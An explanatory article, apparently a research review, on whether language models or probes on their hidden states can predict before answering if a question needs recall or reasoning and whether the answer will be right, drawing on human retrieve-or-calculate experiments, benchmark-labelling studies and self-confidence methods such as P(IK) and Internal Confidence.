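# Can language models predict, before answering, whether a question needs recall or reasoning?

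## Two predictions a model could make before it answers

A large language model retains many facts from the text it was trained on, and it can also work things out from what a question supplies, by inference or calculation. Some questions need recall, some need reasoning, and many need both. Researchers have asked whether a model, or a small classifier applied to its internal state, can identify what a question needs before the model answers. In related work, researchers try to predict whether the coming answer will be right.

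Suppose someone asks a model for the birth year of a minor nineteenth-century botanist, and the model gets it wrong because the correct year rarely appeared in its training text. The same person then asks what two adults and three children pay for a train journey if an adult ticket costs 18 euros and a child's ticket costs half that. The model answers 90 euros instead of 63 because it charges everyone the adult fare.

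The model could correct its answer about the botanist by consulting a biographical dictionary, but not by thinking longer. Reasoning might narrow the range, since a person who published in 1850 was probably alive by 1830, but the model can't infer the exact year from the name. The train fare question, by contrast, already contains every number the model needs, so a search wouldn't help. The model has to work the problem again, perhaps by writing out the steps or using a calculator.

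The botanist's birth year is a recall question because its answer depends mainly on a fact that the prompt (the text given to the model) neither contains nor implies. The train fare is a reasoning question because one can infer or calculate the answer from the prompt and common knowledge. The distinction is not sharp, and researchers dispute which questions count as recall. For example, a schoolchild may calculate 12 × 12 or remember it.

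Before it answers, a model could predict whether a question needs recall or reasoning (type prediction) and whether its answer will be right (success prediction). The two are independent enough that a model could predict success or failure on either type of question.

| | The model's answer will be right | The model's answer will be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Recall question** | "What is the capital of France?" The model can answer directly. | The botanist's birth year. Someone or something has to look it up, or the model should decline. |
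| **Reasoning question** | "Ana is older than Ben and Ben is older than Cal. Who is the oldest?" The model can answer directly. | The train fares. The model should work the problem again. |

An operator can use a success prediction to decide whether to step in, and a type prediction to decide how. Suppose a model answers 60 recall questions and 40 reasoning questions, and gets 24 of the recall questions and 6 of the reasoning questions wrong. An operator with only perfect type predictions would run 60 searches, 36 of them on questions the model would have answered correctly anyway. With only perfect success predictions, the operator could identify the 30 failures but not which remedy each one needed, and sending them all to a search engine would leave the 6 reasoning errors uncorrected. With both predictions, the operator could correct every error with 24 searches and 6 reworkings, provided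 that each remedy works.

A question's type depends mostly on the question itself, but whether the model gets it right also depends on the model and the conditions. A larger model may have retained the botanist's birth year, which moves that question from the right-hand column to the left but leaves it in the same row. Here, "right" means right when the model answers closed-book, without search, documents or other tools.

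### Hidden states, probes and AUROC

A typical language model works on a prompt that software has split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token is turned into a list of numbers, commonly thousands long. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, the model recalculates every token's list from that token's own numbers and those of the tokens before it. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

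Information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token of the prompt is the first place where a hidden state can reflect the whole question. No answer text exists at that point, so it is the natural place to test for prediction "before answering". In a chat system, the last prompt token is often a formatting marker that opens the model's turn rather than a word of the question. It also comes before any thinking tokens, the text that many recent models generate before a final answer.

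Some of the computation that bears on the answer happens before the model writes anything. The pass through the layers that produces the hidden state at the last prompt token also produces the probabilities for the first token of the reply. If a model is asked for the capital of France, its later layers may already favour "Paris" at that point. A classifier that does well on this hidden state could therefore be detecting the beginnings of an answer rather than the type of question.

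The usual classifier for this purpose is a probe. To build one, researchers run a model on many labelled questions, save the hidden state at a chosen token and layer, and train a small classifier to recover the labels from the saved numbers. The model itself stays unchanged. In the simplest version the probe multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

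p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

For type prediction, *p* might be the probability that the question needs recall, and for success prediction, the probability that the answer will be right. Both probes can have the same architecture and differ only in their labels. Researchers then test the probe on questions it was not trained on. A good result shows that the hidden state contains easily extracted information about the label, but not that the model uses that information. The probe may simply have learned phrases that happen to go with one label.

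The most common measure of how well such a score works is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe scores five questions for how likely the model is to get them wrong. The three questions the model gets wrong receive 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the two it gets right receive 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer has the higher score in all but one (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all would not change it, and an operator cannot choose a threshold from a high AUROC alone.

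When judged by AUROC, a prediction of question type can also easily be mistaken for a prediction of error. In the invented set of 100 questions, recall questions account for 80% of the errors but only 51% of the correct answers. A score that only marks every recall question as risky would predict errors with an AUROC of 0.64, even though it contains no information about which birth years the model has retained.

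### A human precedent: retrieve or calculate

People face a similar choice when they see an arithmetic problem, since they may remember the answer or need to calculate it. Psychologists use "feeling of knowing" for how strongly a person believes they can recall an answer. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) studied what this feeling is based on when it comes before the answer.

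In *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997), participants solved problems with pairs of two-digit numbers, such as 23 × 27, which few people know by heart. Some problems came back many times, so participants gradually learned the answers. For each problem, they had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer and calculating it. They then had 1.4 seconds to begin answering if they had chosen to retrieve, or 20 seconds if they had chosen to calculate. The experimenters kept the first limit short so that nobody could recall the answer before choosing.

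The pay-offs heavily favoured correct retrievals that came on time. Without this incentive, a cautious participant would calculate every answer. In their follow-up to the 1992 experiment, Schunn and colleagues awarded 50 points for a correct, punctual retrieval, 5 for a correct, punctual calculation, and 1 for a correct answer when either the choice or the answer came late. A thousand points were worth a dollar.

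The incentive caused trouble in the first of the two 1992 experiments, which mixed multiplication with addition. Many participants always chose "retrieve" for the additions and then raced to add the numbers in the time allowed. For the second experiment, Reder and Ritter replaced addition with a slower, invented operation called "sharp". To find 52 sharp 34, one adds the tens digits (5 + 3 = 8) and the units digits (2 + 4 = 6), multiplies the two sums together and then by three (8 × 6 × 3 = 144), and keeps the last two digits, 44. Participants did 200 training trials on 18 problems, half of them multiplication and half sharp.

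Participants who rapidly chose to retrieve an answer could usually do so, and those who chose to calculate usually could not have retrieved it. But Reder and Ritter also included problems with the operation switched, so that someone who had practised 23 × 27 might see 23 sharp 27. Participants had never learned the answers to these problems, yet they chose "retrieve" for them as often as for the practised ones. Their choices were better predicted by how often they had seen the parts of a problem than by whether they knew its answer.

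Schunn and colleagues designed their follow-up to rule out another explanation, that participants may have mistaken the switched problem for the old one and started to recall the old answer. In that case the choice would still have rested on an answer, though the wrong one. For a quarter of the trials, they used problems that participants could answer on only two of every seven showings. On the other five, the screen went blank as soon as the participant had chosen. These problems became familiar, but participants did not learn their answers well. Across the 20 participants in the analysis, people knew the answer 9.6% of the time, against 25.9% for ordinary problems. If any answer, right or wrong, had driven the choice, participants should have chosen "retrieve" less often for the blanked problems. At equal total exposure, they chose it just as often. This is fairly strong evidence for familiarity,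 since extra showings without an answer raised the rate of "retrieve" choices but did not speed up the answers.

Familiarity was still a useful guide. Schunn and colleagues measured the accuracy of the choice with gamma, a ranking score that runs from −1 to 1, and obtained 0.82 for multiplication and 0.87 for sharp. A gamma of 0.82 means that the choice put 91% of pairs in the right order, excluding ties. A choice between two buttons produces many ties, so an AUROC on the same data would be lower. *The Unconscious Feeling of Knowing* (Spehn and Reder, 2000) explains that familiarity is useful because people probably do know the answers to problems they have seen often. The switched problems deliberately broke that link, and accuracy on ordinary problems alone would not have shown what the choice depended on.

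Schunn and colleagues also proposed a reason for people to make a preliminary judgement instead of simply trying to remember the answer. In their computer model of memory, each number, each operation and each whole problem is a node in a network. Reading "23 × 27" activates the nodes for its parts, and activation spreads from them to the problems that contain them. If the most active problem node is strong enough, the person tends to choose retrieval. The judgement takes almost no extra effort, because reading the problem has already produced the activation. The multiplication sign is linked to so many problems that it passes very little activation to any one of them, which is why switching it made no difference. With a separate threshold for each participant, the model accounted for 85% of the variance in the 1992 choices. A rival model, in which people chose "retrieve" more often as the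 session went on, accounted for 71%.

The psychologist Asher Koriat had argued that a feeling of knowing reflects how much comes to mind during a search of memory, whether or not it is correct. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, proposed that familiarity affects the feeling early, and that what the search brings to mind affects it later, but only when familiarity is high enough to keep the search going. Spehn and Reder accept that both influences exist but think this proposal understates the early signal, which in their view determines whether a person tries to retrieve the answer at all.

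Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, found a physical trace of the early signal when they repeated the task while recording electrical activity from the scalp. On trials where participants went on to retrieve correctly, the recordings differed from those on calculation trials as early as 180 to 280 milliseconds after the problem appeared, well before the deadline for choosing. Nine of the 35 participants never retrieved a correct answer in time, and their recordings lacked this difference. Because the comparison averaged over many trials, it does not show that the recordings could be used to predict a single choice, which is what a probe on a language model attempts for each question.

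None of these experiments tested type prediction as defined above, because 23 × 27 counts as a reasoning question however often a person has seen it. A participant who pressed "retrieve" was predicting that retrieval would succeed, and the experimenters scored the choice by whether a correct answer followed within the time limit. An older line of Reder's work comes closer, because participants judged statements about a story either by finding the statement in memory or by reasoning about whether it was plausible. Spehn and Reder describe how one group read stories that explicitly stated 80% of the plausible test items, while another group read stories that stated 20%. Response times showed that the two groups relied on direct retrieval to different degrees, yet participants reported no awareness of their strategies or of the proportions. On a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory web page,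 *Implicit vs. Explicit (or unconscious vs. conscious) Strategy Adaptivity*, Reder adds that participants assumed they had always searched memory first. In people, at least, a signal can steer the choice between recall and reasoning without their being able to report it. Asking a model what a question needs and probing its hidden states for the same thing are therefore separate tests that may give different results.

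## Labelling questions as recall or reasoning

To train or test predictions of a question's type, researchers need questions already labelled "recall" or "reasoning". These labels are harder to produce than labels for success prediction, which come from running the model and checking its answer, because there is no answer key for a question's type. Researchers have labelled questions using the benchmark they came from, another model's judgement, a trained classifier, and experiments that add facts to a question or change its contents, and each method produces different errors.

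### Benchmarks, judges and classifiers

The simplest method gives every question in a benchmark the same label, such as recall for a trivia collection and reasoning for a mathematics collection. This mislabels some questions when a benchmark contains both kinds. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, often serves as a test of reasoning, but Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, point to an item that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. That item needs recall, because someone who has never seen the term "appeal to ignorance" can hardly derive it.

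*KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used a model to sort 7,340 questions from three Korean benchmarks and found that 61.1% needed only a stored fact or rule. The share ranged from 50.6% to 73.6% across the benchmarks, so labelling each whole benchmark "recall" would mislabel between a quarter and a half of its questions. Benchmarks also differ in wording and format, and a probe trained on whole-benchmark labels may learn those differences instead of the question type.

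A judge model can label each question separately, as Hong and colleagues (2025) did with GPT-4o scores for their work on hidden states. The labels depend heavily on the judge's instructions. *MediQAl* (2025), a set of French medical questions, used a judge prompt that defines reasoning questions as "complicated, reasoning-heavy questions" and asks for a one-word verdict. This definition is circular, and the word "complicated" may lead the judge to confuse reasoning with difficulty. *MedXpertQA* (2025), another medical benchmark, gave GPT-4o an expert's answer and explanation with each question, and its prompt separated reasoning from general difficulty. Reviewers then checked a random tenth of the labels and found 28 errors among 490 text questions and 11 among 400 multimodal questions.

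Seeing a worked solution helps a model rate how hard a question's knowledge is to apply, but not what knowledge the question demands. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate every question on both, and compared its ratings with those of two people on 60 questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When GPT-5.4 also saw a model-written solution, kappa for application rose from 0.47 to 0.69, above the 0.60 between the two people. Kappa for knowledge fell from 0.67 to 0.56, and GPT-5.4 tended to rate specialised facts as school-level.

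Newer judges still have trouble telling recall from reasoning. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a person and Claude Fable 5.1 labelled statements in models' answers to geographic questions. They disagreed most often (88 cases) over whether a statement followed from the briefing in the prompt or came from memory. One such statement was that convenience stores offer little fresh produce, which a model could either infer or remember.

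Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to label medical questions in bulk. They fine-tuned PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, on MedXpertQA, in which 1,861 questions were labelled as reasoning and 589 as knowledge. On 100 held-out questions, half of each type, the classifier's labels matched the existing labels 81% of the time. A medical expert who labelled the same questions independently matched the existing labels 79% of the time, and the classifier's labels matched the expert's 81% of the time. They then ran the classifier on 12,609 questions from 11 benchmarks, and it marked 32.8% of them as reasoning-heavy.

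Thapa and colleagues describe their training labels as expert annotations, but GPT-4o assigned them, so the classifier learned to reproduce GPT-4o's labels. The expert who labelled questions from scratch disagreed with GPT-4o 21% of the time, while the MedXpertQA reviewers, who checked existing text labels, disagreed 6% of the time. Part of that gap may arise because knowledge questions, the rarer type, made up half of the test set.

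The classifier may also rely heavily on question length. A simpler classifier that used only the number of words in each question reached 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With 100 questions, these measured accuracies are each uncertain by eight or nine points either way. Some of the errors fit this explanation. One question gives a paragraph of history, vital signs and laboratory results for a 47-year-old woman with high blood sugar, but only asks which test screens for kidney disease. The expert labelled it knowledge, while the classifier labelled it reasoning. The classifier made the opposite error on a short question about a boy with bleeding joints.

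Length could distort the shares for whole benchmarks in the same way. The classifier marked 97.7% of the questions in MedBullets, which presents patient cases, as reasoning-heavy. It gave the same label to 3.8% of the biology and medicine questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark that researchers commonly use to test reasoning.

### Experiments on the question

One can give a model the facts it might lack and see whether its answer improves, rather than ask someone for an opinion. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call their version of this test KRUX in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They first had DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, solve a question in writing. R1 then extracted general statements of fact from that text, leaving out anything specific to the question or its answer. The researchers gave a weaker model these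 statements, followed by the question.

With R1's facts, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GPQA rose from 35.3% to 47.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 28.1% to 43.6%. Facts extracted from the weaker models' own reasoning made almost no difference, so the extra text alone does not explain the improvement.

However, an improvement has more than one possible cause. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. They found evidence of this after fine-tuning Qwen on mathematics alone. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the original model scored 63.7% when given facts from the fine-tuned model's reasoning and 59.0% when given facts from its own. Yet when asked about the fine-tuned model's facts directly, the original model knew them just as well (82.5% against 81.5%). A strong model's choice of facts can also point towards the solution, leaving the weaker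 model with less reasoning to do.

When used to label single questions, the test also works only on those the model gets wrong, because a right answer can't improve. A probe trained on these labels would learn a mixture of question type and whether the model answers correctly.

In *ISOSCI*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write partners for existing science problems, so that both problems in a pair need the same steps but knowledge of different subjects. In one pair, a physics question asks for the pressure of a gas (PV = nRT) and a chemistry question asks for the acidity of a solution (pH = −log √(K_a·C)). Both require recalling a formula, inserting the given values and calculating. A model that solves only the gas problem presumably lacks the chemistry knowledge.

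The benchmark has 144 such pairs. Abdaljalil and colleagues used it to compare five reasoning configurations with standard ones, and in two of these comparisons they switched thinking on and off in the same model. They reasoned that if thinking improved the steps themselves, it should help with both members of a pair. In 63 of the 69 cases (91.3%) where a pair showed any gain, only one member improved. They concluded that thinking mostly helps models retrieve knowledge.

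That conclusion doesn't follow from the figure. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B gained 21 questions and lost 20, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 and lost 9. Both changes look like noise. If the gains in all five comparisons had fallen on questions at random, about 97% of the affected pairs would have improved on only one question, slightly more than the observed 91.3%. Some pairs are also badly matched. In one published example, both questions need the same theorem from statistics, and the answer printed for the chemistry question is 0.6247, which is the answer to the physics question, instead of the correct 0.878.

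Kim and colleagues instead built pairs by keeping the knowledge fixed and making it harder to apply. They had a model list the facts behind an existing question and write a new question that needed only those facts. Without the list, 20.4% of the new questions required outside knowledge, compared with 1.9% with it. Controlling the knowledge this way takes a lot of work, and only 287 of 1,964 candidates made it into the final set after automated checks, revisions and human review.

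Changing the numbers in a familiar problem can expose a memorised answer. If a model solves a well-known word problem about train tickets at 18 euros but fails when the price is 23, it may have remembered the original answer. As Nwadike and colleagues describe, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) replaced the fixed questions of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, with many controlled variants.

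A single failure on a variant proves little, because the new numbers may be harder to work with. Success is not conclusive either. Nwadike and colleagues argue that a model that has seen thousands of similar problems can complete a familiar pattern without searching for the right steps, which their definition of reasoning requires. The method also tests how a model reached its answer, and it does not apply to a question like "What is the capital of France?"

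### Five questions worked by hand

For each of five questions, the table lists what a solver needs to know and what the solver must then do with that knowledge. If a question can be answered in two ways, the table gives both.

| Question | Facts missing from the prompt | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| What is 7 × 8? | The stored product, 56; or only how to add | None; or add up seven eights |
| What is 17 × 24? | Single-digit products | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; 340 + 68 = 408 |
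| How many days passed between the fall of the Berlin Wall and German reunification? | 9 November 1989; 3 October 1990; the lengths of the months | Count 365 days to 9 November 1990, then subtract the 37 days after 3 October: 328 |
| A boy has bleeding gums and bleeding into his joints, and two uncles have the same problem. Which clotting factor does he lack? | These signs suggest haemophilia; its most common form is a lack of factor VIII | Match the signs and family history to the disease, then choose the likeliest form |
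| Who was the tenth king of Nepal? | Birendra; or the kings in order | None; or count to the tenth |

Both multiplications are labelled as reasoning questions, although most adults remember the answer 56 and only have to calculate 408. The question about Germany doesn't fit either label well, because a model could get a date wrong or miscount the days, and each label covers only one of these errors. A search could correct the date but not the miscount.

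The expert labelled the question about the boy, adapted from an example in Thapa and colleagues, as reasoning, and the classifier labelled it as knowledge. Both labels are defensible, because a doctor may connect the signs to factor VIII at once, while a student may need to identify the disease first.

### Two scores instead of one label

The German question needs one score for the knowledge it requires and another for how the solver must use that knowledge. Kim and colleagues used two such scales. Their knowledge scale runs from K0 (none) through K1 (common sense) and K2 (school knowledge) to K3 (specialised professional knowledge). On their application scale, A0 means the recalled fact is the answer. At A1, the question makes clear how the knowledge applies. At A2, the solver must judge whether the case meets a rule's condition, and at A3 the solver must choose between competing rules.

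In the Korean benchmarks, 39.6% of questions needed specialised knowledge but no application (K3 and A0), and another 12.7% needed specialised knowledge and involved competing rules (K3 and A3). Overall, 35.1% of questions needed both some application and at least school-level knowledge. Labelling these questions as only recall or only reasoning would leave out one of the two demands.

Models' errors also support using two scores. Kim and colleagues collected 5,808 wrong answers from three Korean models and had GPT-5.4 identify the main cause of each. On questions that needed only recall, 69.8% of the errors came from missing or mistaken knowledge and 21.1% from applying knowledge badly. On questions that required application, the two causes were about equally common, at 40.5–44.8% for knowledge and 36.6–44.0% for application. Evidently, a model can still miss a question for lack of knowledge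 even when the knowledge is hard to apply. This evidence is weaker because GPT-5.4 also assigned the ratings, using the same model-written solutions for both tasks.

Two scores are therefore more useful than one label, because a researcher can turn scores into yes-or-no labels by setting cut-offs but can't recover the scores from a label. The scales still need adapting to the material. Kim and colleagues' application scale measures how hard it is to connect a rule to a case, so a long multiplication would score low on it. For arithmetic, a count of steps would be more useful.

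Even accurate scores describe only the question, not what a model has memorised. A model that has memorised 17 × 24 = 408 can skip the calculation, and one that remembers both German dates only has to do the counting. How much a model has stored depends heavily on its size. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested four versions of Google's Gemma 3 on facts from Wikipedia. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, neither stored nor could otherwise supply 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the largest, which has 27 billion.

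A label from an experiment such as KRUX holds only for the model tested. Ratings of the question apply across models, but they don't show whether a given model will use recall or reasoning. For predicting question type, it makes sense to use the ratings as labels and record separately whether the model has the facts. Otherwise, a probe could score well on "needs a fact" by detecting which questions the model will get wrong.

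### Single facts that take thinking to recall

Three studies from 2026 found that thinking tokens improve the recall of single facts. This is surprising because reciting a date, unlike answering a reasoning question, doesn't seem to involve any steps to think through.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on closed-book questions. When they let it think instead of forcing it to skip its thinking, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 60.1% on TriviaQA and from 24.6% to 30.7% on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches.

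Adding the words "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised accuracy on TriviaQA by another 1.1 points. On mathematics, the same words slightly lowered accuracy for three of the four models tested and raised it for GPT-5.2. Ma and Hewitt suspected that developers had trained these models to think well about mathematics but not about their own stored knowledge. They therefore trained GPT-OSS-20B further with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, rewarding correct final answers, and its accuracy rose to 70.0%.

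It is less clear that the model learned to think better. Its thinking grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and the model often just stated the right answer earlier. On SimpleQA, a set of much harder factual questions, the rise from 3.5% to 4.1% was not statistically significant.

Thinking might help on trivia questions because some of them require several steps. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking to Recall*, using SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA in which 903 of the 1,000 questions involve a single step. They switched thinking on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, collected up to 100 answers per question, and measured how often at least one of *k* answers was right. Thinking raised this figure for every model and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B at some values of *k*. The benefit was no larger on questions tagged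 as multi-step or as requiring reasoning. The tags were a poor guide to where thinking would help, although there were so few of these questions that a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

Gekhman and colleagues propose two mechanisms. One is extra computation, since each thinking token gives the model another pass through its layers before it answers. To separate this effect from that of the thinking's content, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%.

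A single "Let me think." helped less than the long version, so the improvement did not come only from switching the model into its thinking mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined, and filler never did as well as real thinking.

The other mechanism is priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking switched off. These facts worked considerably better than filler of similar length and recovered most of the benefit of thinking.

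One of their examples is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. The model answered "Jitari Malla" with thinking off, but with thinking on it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when it was given the facts from that list, excluding the statement that named the tenth king. When it was given filler instead, it named the seventh king. Gekhman et al. and Ma and Hewitt both compare the effect to activation spreading between related memories, the idea behind Schunn et al.'s model of how people choose between retrieving an answer and calculating it. These experiments do not establish that language models and people share a mechanism.

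Priming can also mislead, because the model may invent the related facts. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in each passage of thinking with a search-enabled model. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of the passages with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 32.2% of those with at least one false fact. On SimpleQA-Verified, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%. Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared passages about the same question.

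If thinking helps a model reach facts it has already stored, it should do little for facts it has not stored. Calderon and colleagues tested this with 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the article up to the point where the answer appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question, without thinking. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the article, two in the article's direction and two in reverse. For example, a model might have to name the club where Oasis played its first show and, in reverse, the band that played its first show at that club. They used the results to sort each fact into one of five profiles for each model.

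| Stored | Recalled without thinking | Recalled with thinking | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Not needed | Direct recall |
| Yes | No | Yes | Recall with thinking |
| Yes | No | No | Recall failure |
| No | No | Yes | Inference without encoding |
| No | No | No | Encoding failure |

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and at most a fifth of those that were not stored. The models were also more consistent with thinking on, which counts against the idea that thinking merely produces a wider range of guesses.

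The test's scoring rules exaggerate the gap between storage and recall. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if the model answered all four questions correctly. The comparison between thinking and not thinking is fairer because both were tested on the same four questions.

Thinking improved recall most for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, nearly as many as from the most-visited fifth (99.5%). Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. A large model may have stored a rare fact, such as a minor botanist's birth year, but fail to recall it at once. Thinking longer could help in that case, but it is unlikely to help a model that never stored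 the year.

A question that needs recall may therefore still need thinking. It is also unsafe to conclude that a question needs reasoning because thinking helped. Li and colleagues used a similar rule to build a set of 1,260 science questions that OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong with little thinking and right with a lot. People who examined a sample attributed 90% of the wrong answers to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge, so the rule seems to work for difficult science problems. But applied to GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA, it would label at least 14.9% of the trivia questions as reasoning questions.

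## Asking the model before it answers

The simplest way to get either prediction is to ask the model for it before it answers. One can ask whether the question needs a stored fact or a derivation, which gives a type prediction. For a success prediction, one can ask the model for a yes or no on whether it can answer the question, or for a number giving how likely it is to be right.

A model can be right about whether a question needs recall or reasoning and wrong about whether it will answer correctly, or the reverse. Asked about the botanist's birth year, it might get both right by replying "a stored fact", "no" and "5%". Asked about the train fares, it might correctly reply "a derivation", but also reply "yes" and "95%" and then get the answer wrong by charging the children the full fare. Nearly all the research is about predicting success.

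### P(IK): training a model to predict its own success

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate the probability that they know the answer to a question, which they called P(IK), for "I know". To make the training labels, they had a model answer each question 30 times with some randomness in its choice of words. If 20 answers were right, they put the question into the training set 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know", so the model would learn to give it a score of about two thirds.

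They considered having the model state its confidence in words, in steps of 10%, but saw no major gains in early experiments. Instead, they added a small extra output to the model and read the score from it at the last token of the question. Unlike a probe, P(IK) required them to train the whole model along with the new output.

One version of a 52-billion-parameter model was trained only on trivia, and another on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction and code. Neither was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the AUROC of each version's scores.

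| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA (supply the missing last word of a passage) | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The version trained on trivia did even better on arithmetic than on trivia. The arithmetic included both 36 + 32 and 7,781 − 5,071, which clearly differ in difficulty, so the result may not show that self-knowledge carries over from recall to reasoning. On GSM8K, where difficulty is less obvious from the wording, the AUROC was only 0.62. The scores were also unreliable as probabilities on new tasks. On LAMBADA, for example, the trivia-trained model gave almost every question a low score.

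P(IK) changed sensibly with the information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho hall. On GSM8K, P(IK) generally rose as they revealed more of a worked solution. Wrong solutions raised it less than right ones, and solutions to unrelated problems lowered it.

A low P(IK) doesn't show whether the model lacks a fact or a way to derive the answer. Comparing how much P(IK) rises when the model is given a relevant article and when it is given a worked solution might distinguish the two, but Kadavath and colleagues did not try this.

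### Internal Confidence

P(IK) requires many sampled answers and further training. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, proposed Internal Confidence, which requires neither. They prompt the model to reply only "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer a question accurately, but they don't let it write the reply. Instead, they take the hidden state at the last token and calculate how strongly it favours each word. If those strengths are *y* for "Yes" and *n* for "No", the confidence is:

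P(YES) = e^y / (e^y + e^n)

Chen and colleagues make the same calculation at earlier layers and earlier tokens, which gives a grid of P(YES) values. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the value that best separated the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't came from layer 27, several layers before the last.

Finding the best layer and token for each task would take labelled examples, so Chen and colleagues use a weighted average centred on the last layer and last token. A layer *d* steps from the last one gets a weight proportional to e^(−d²), which gives the last layer 72% of the weight, the one before it 27%, and the third from last about 1%. They average each token's values across layers, then average the results across tokens by the same rule. The last two layers at the last two tokens therefore carry 97% of the total weight.

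They tested three models on TriviaQA, science exam questions (SciQ) and GSM8K, and obtained these AUROCs:

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

These scores are better than guessing but far from reliable. The averaging raised Qwen's mean AUROC from 0.61 with plain P(YES) to 0.67 but made no difference for Phi.

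On mathematics, a simpler measure did about as well without asking the model anything. It adds up how improbable each token of the question is under the model, so it tends to rise with the question's length. Its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.64 for Phi and 0.66 for the other two models. The yes-or-no question may therefore add little information on mathematics beyond the question's length and unusual wording.

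Plain P(YES) failed on TruthfulQA, whose questions people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Its AUROC was 0.40 for Phi and 0.43 for Llama, so both models tended to give "Yes" a higher probability on the questions they got wrong. Familiarity could explain this, as it did when people tried to retrieve answers to switched arithmetic problems that they had never learned. Internal Confidence reached 0.56 and 0.63 on TruthfulQA, but only after Chen and colleagues used 100 labelled examples to choose a better centre.

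The method's main advantage is speed. With Qwen on GSM8K, it took 0.3 seconds per question, while methods that generate an answer first took 10 to 181 seconds. On TriviaQA, the best of those slower methods was more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.72 for the faster method.

### What newer models reply

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models whether they knew the answer to a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, asked the question itself. Gemini 3 Flash's yes-or-no replies matched its results on 90.7% of questions. Replying "yes" every time would have matched on 92.7%, because the model answered that share of the questions correctly. Always replying "yes" would also have matched more often for GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

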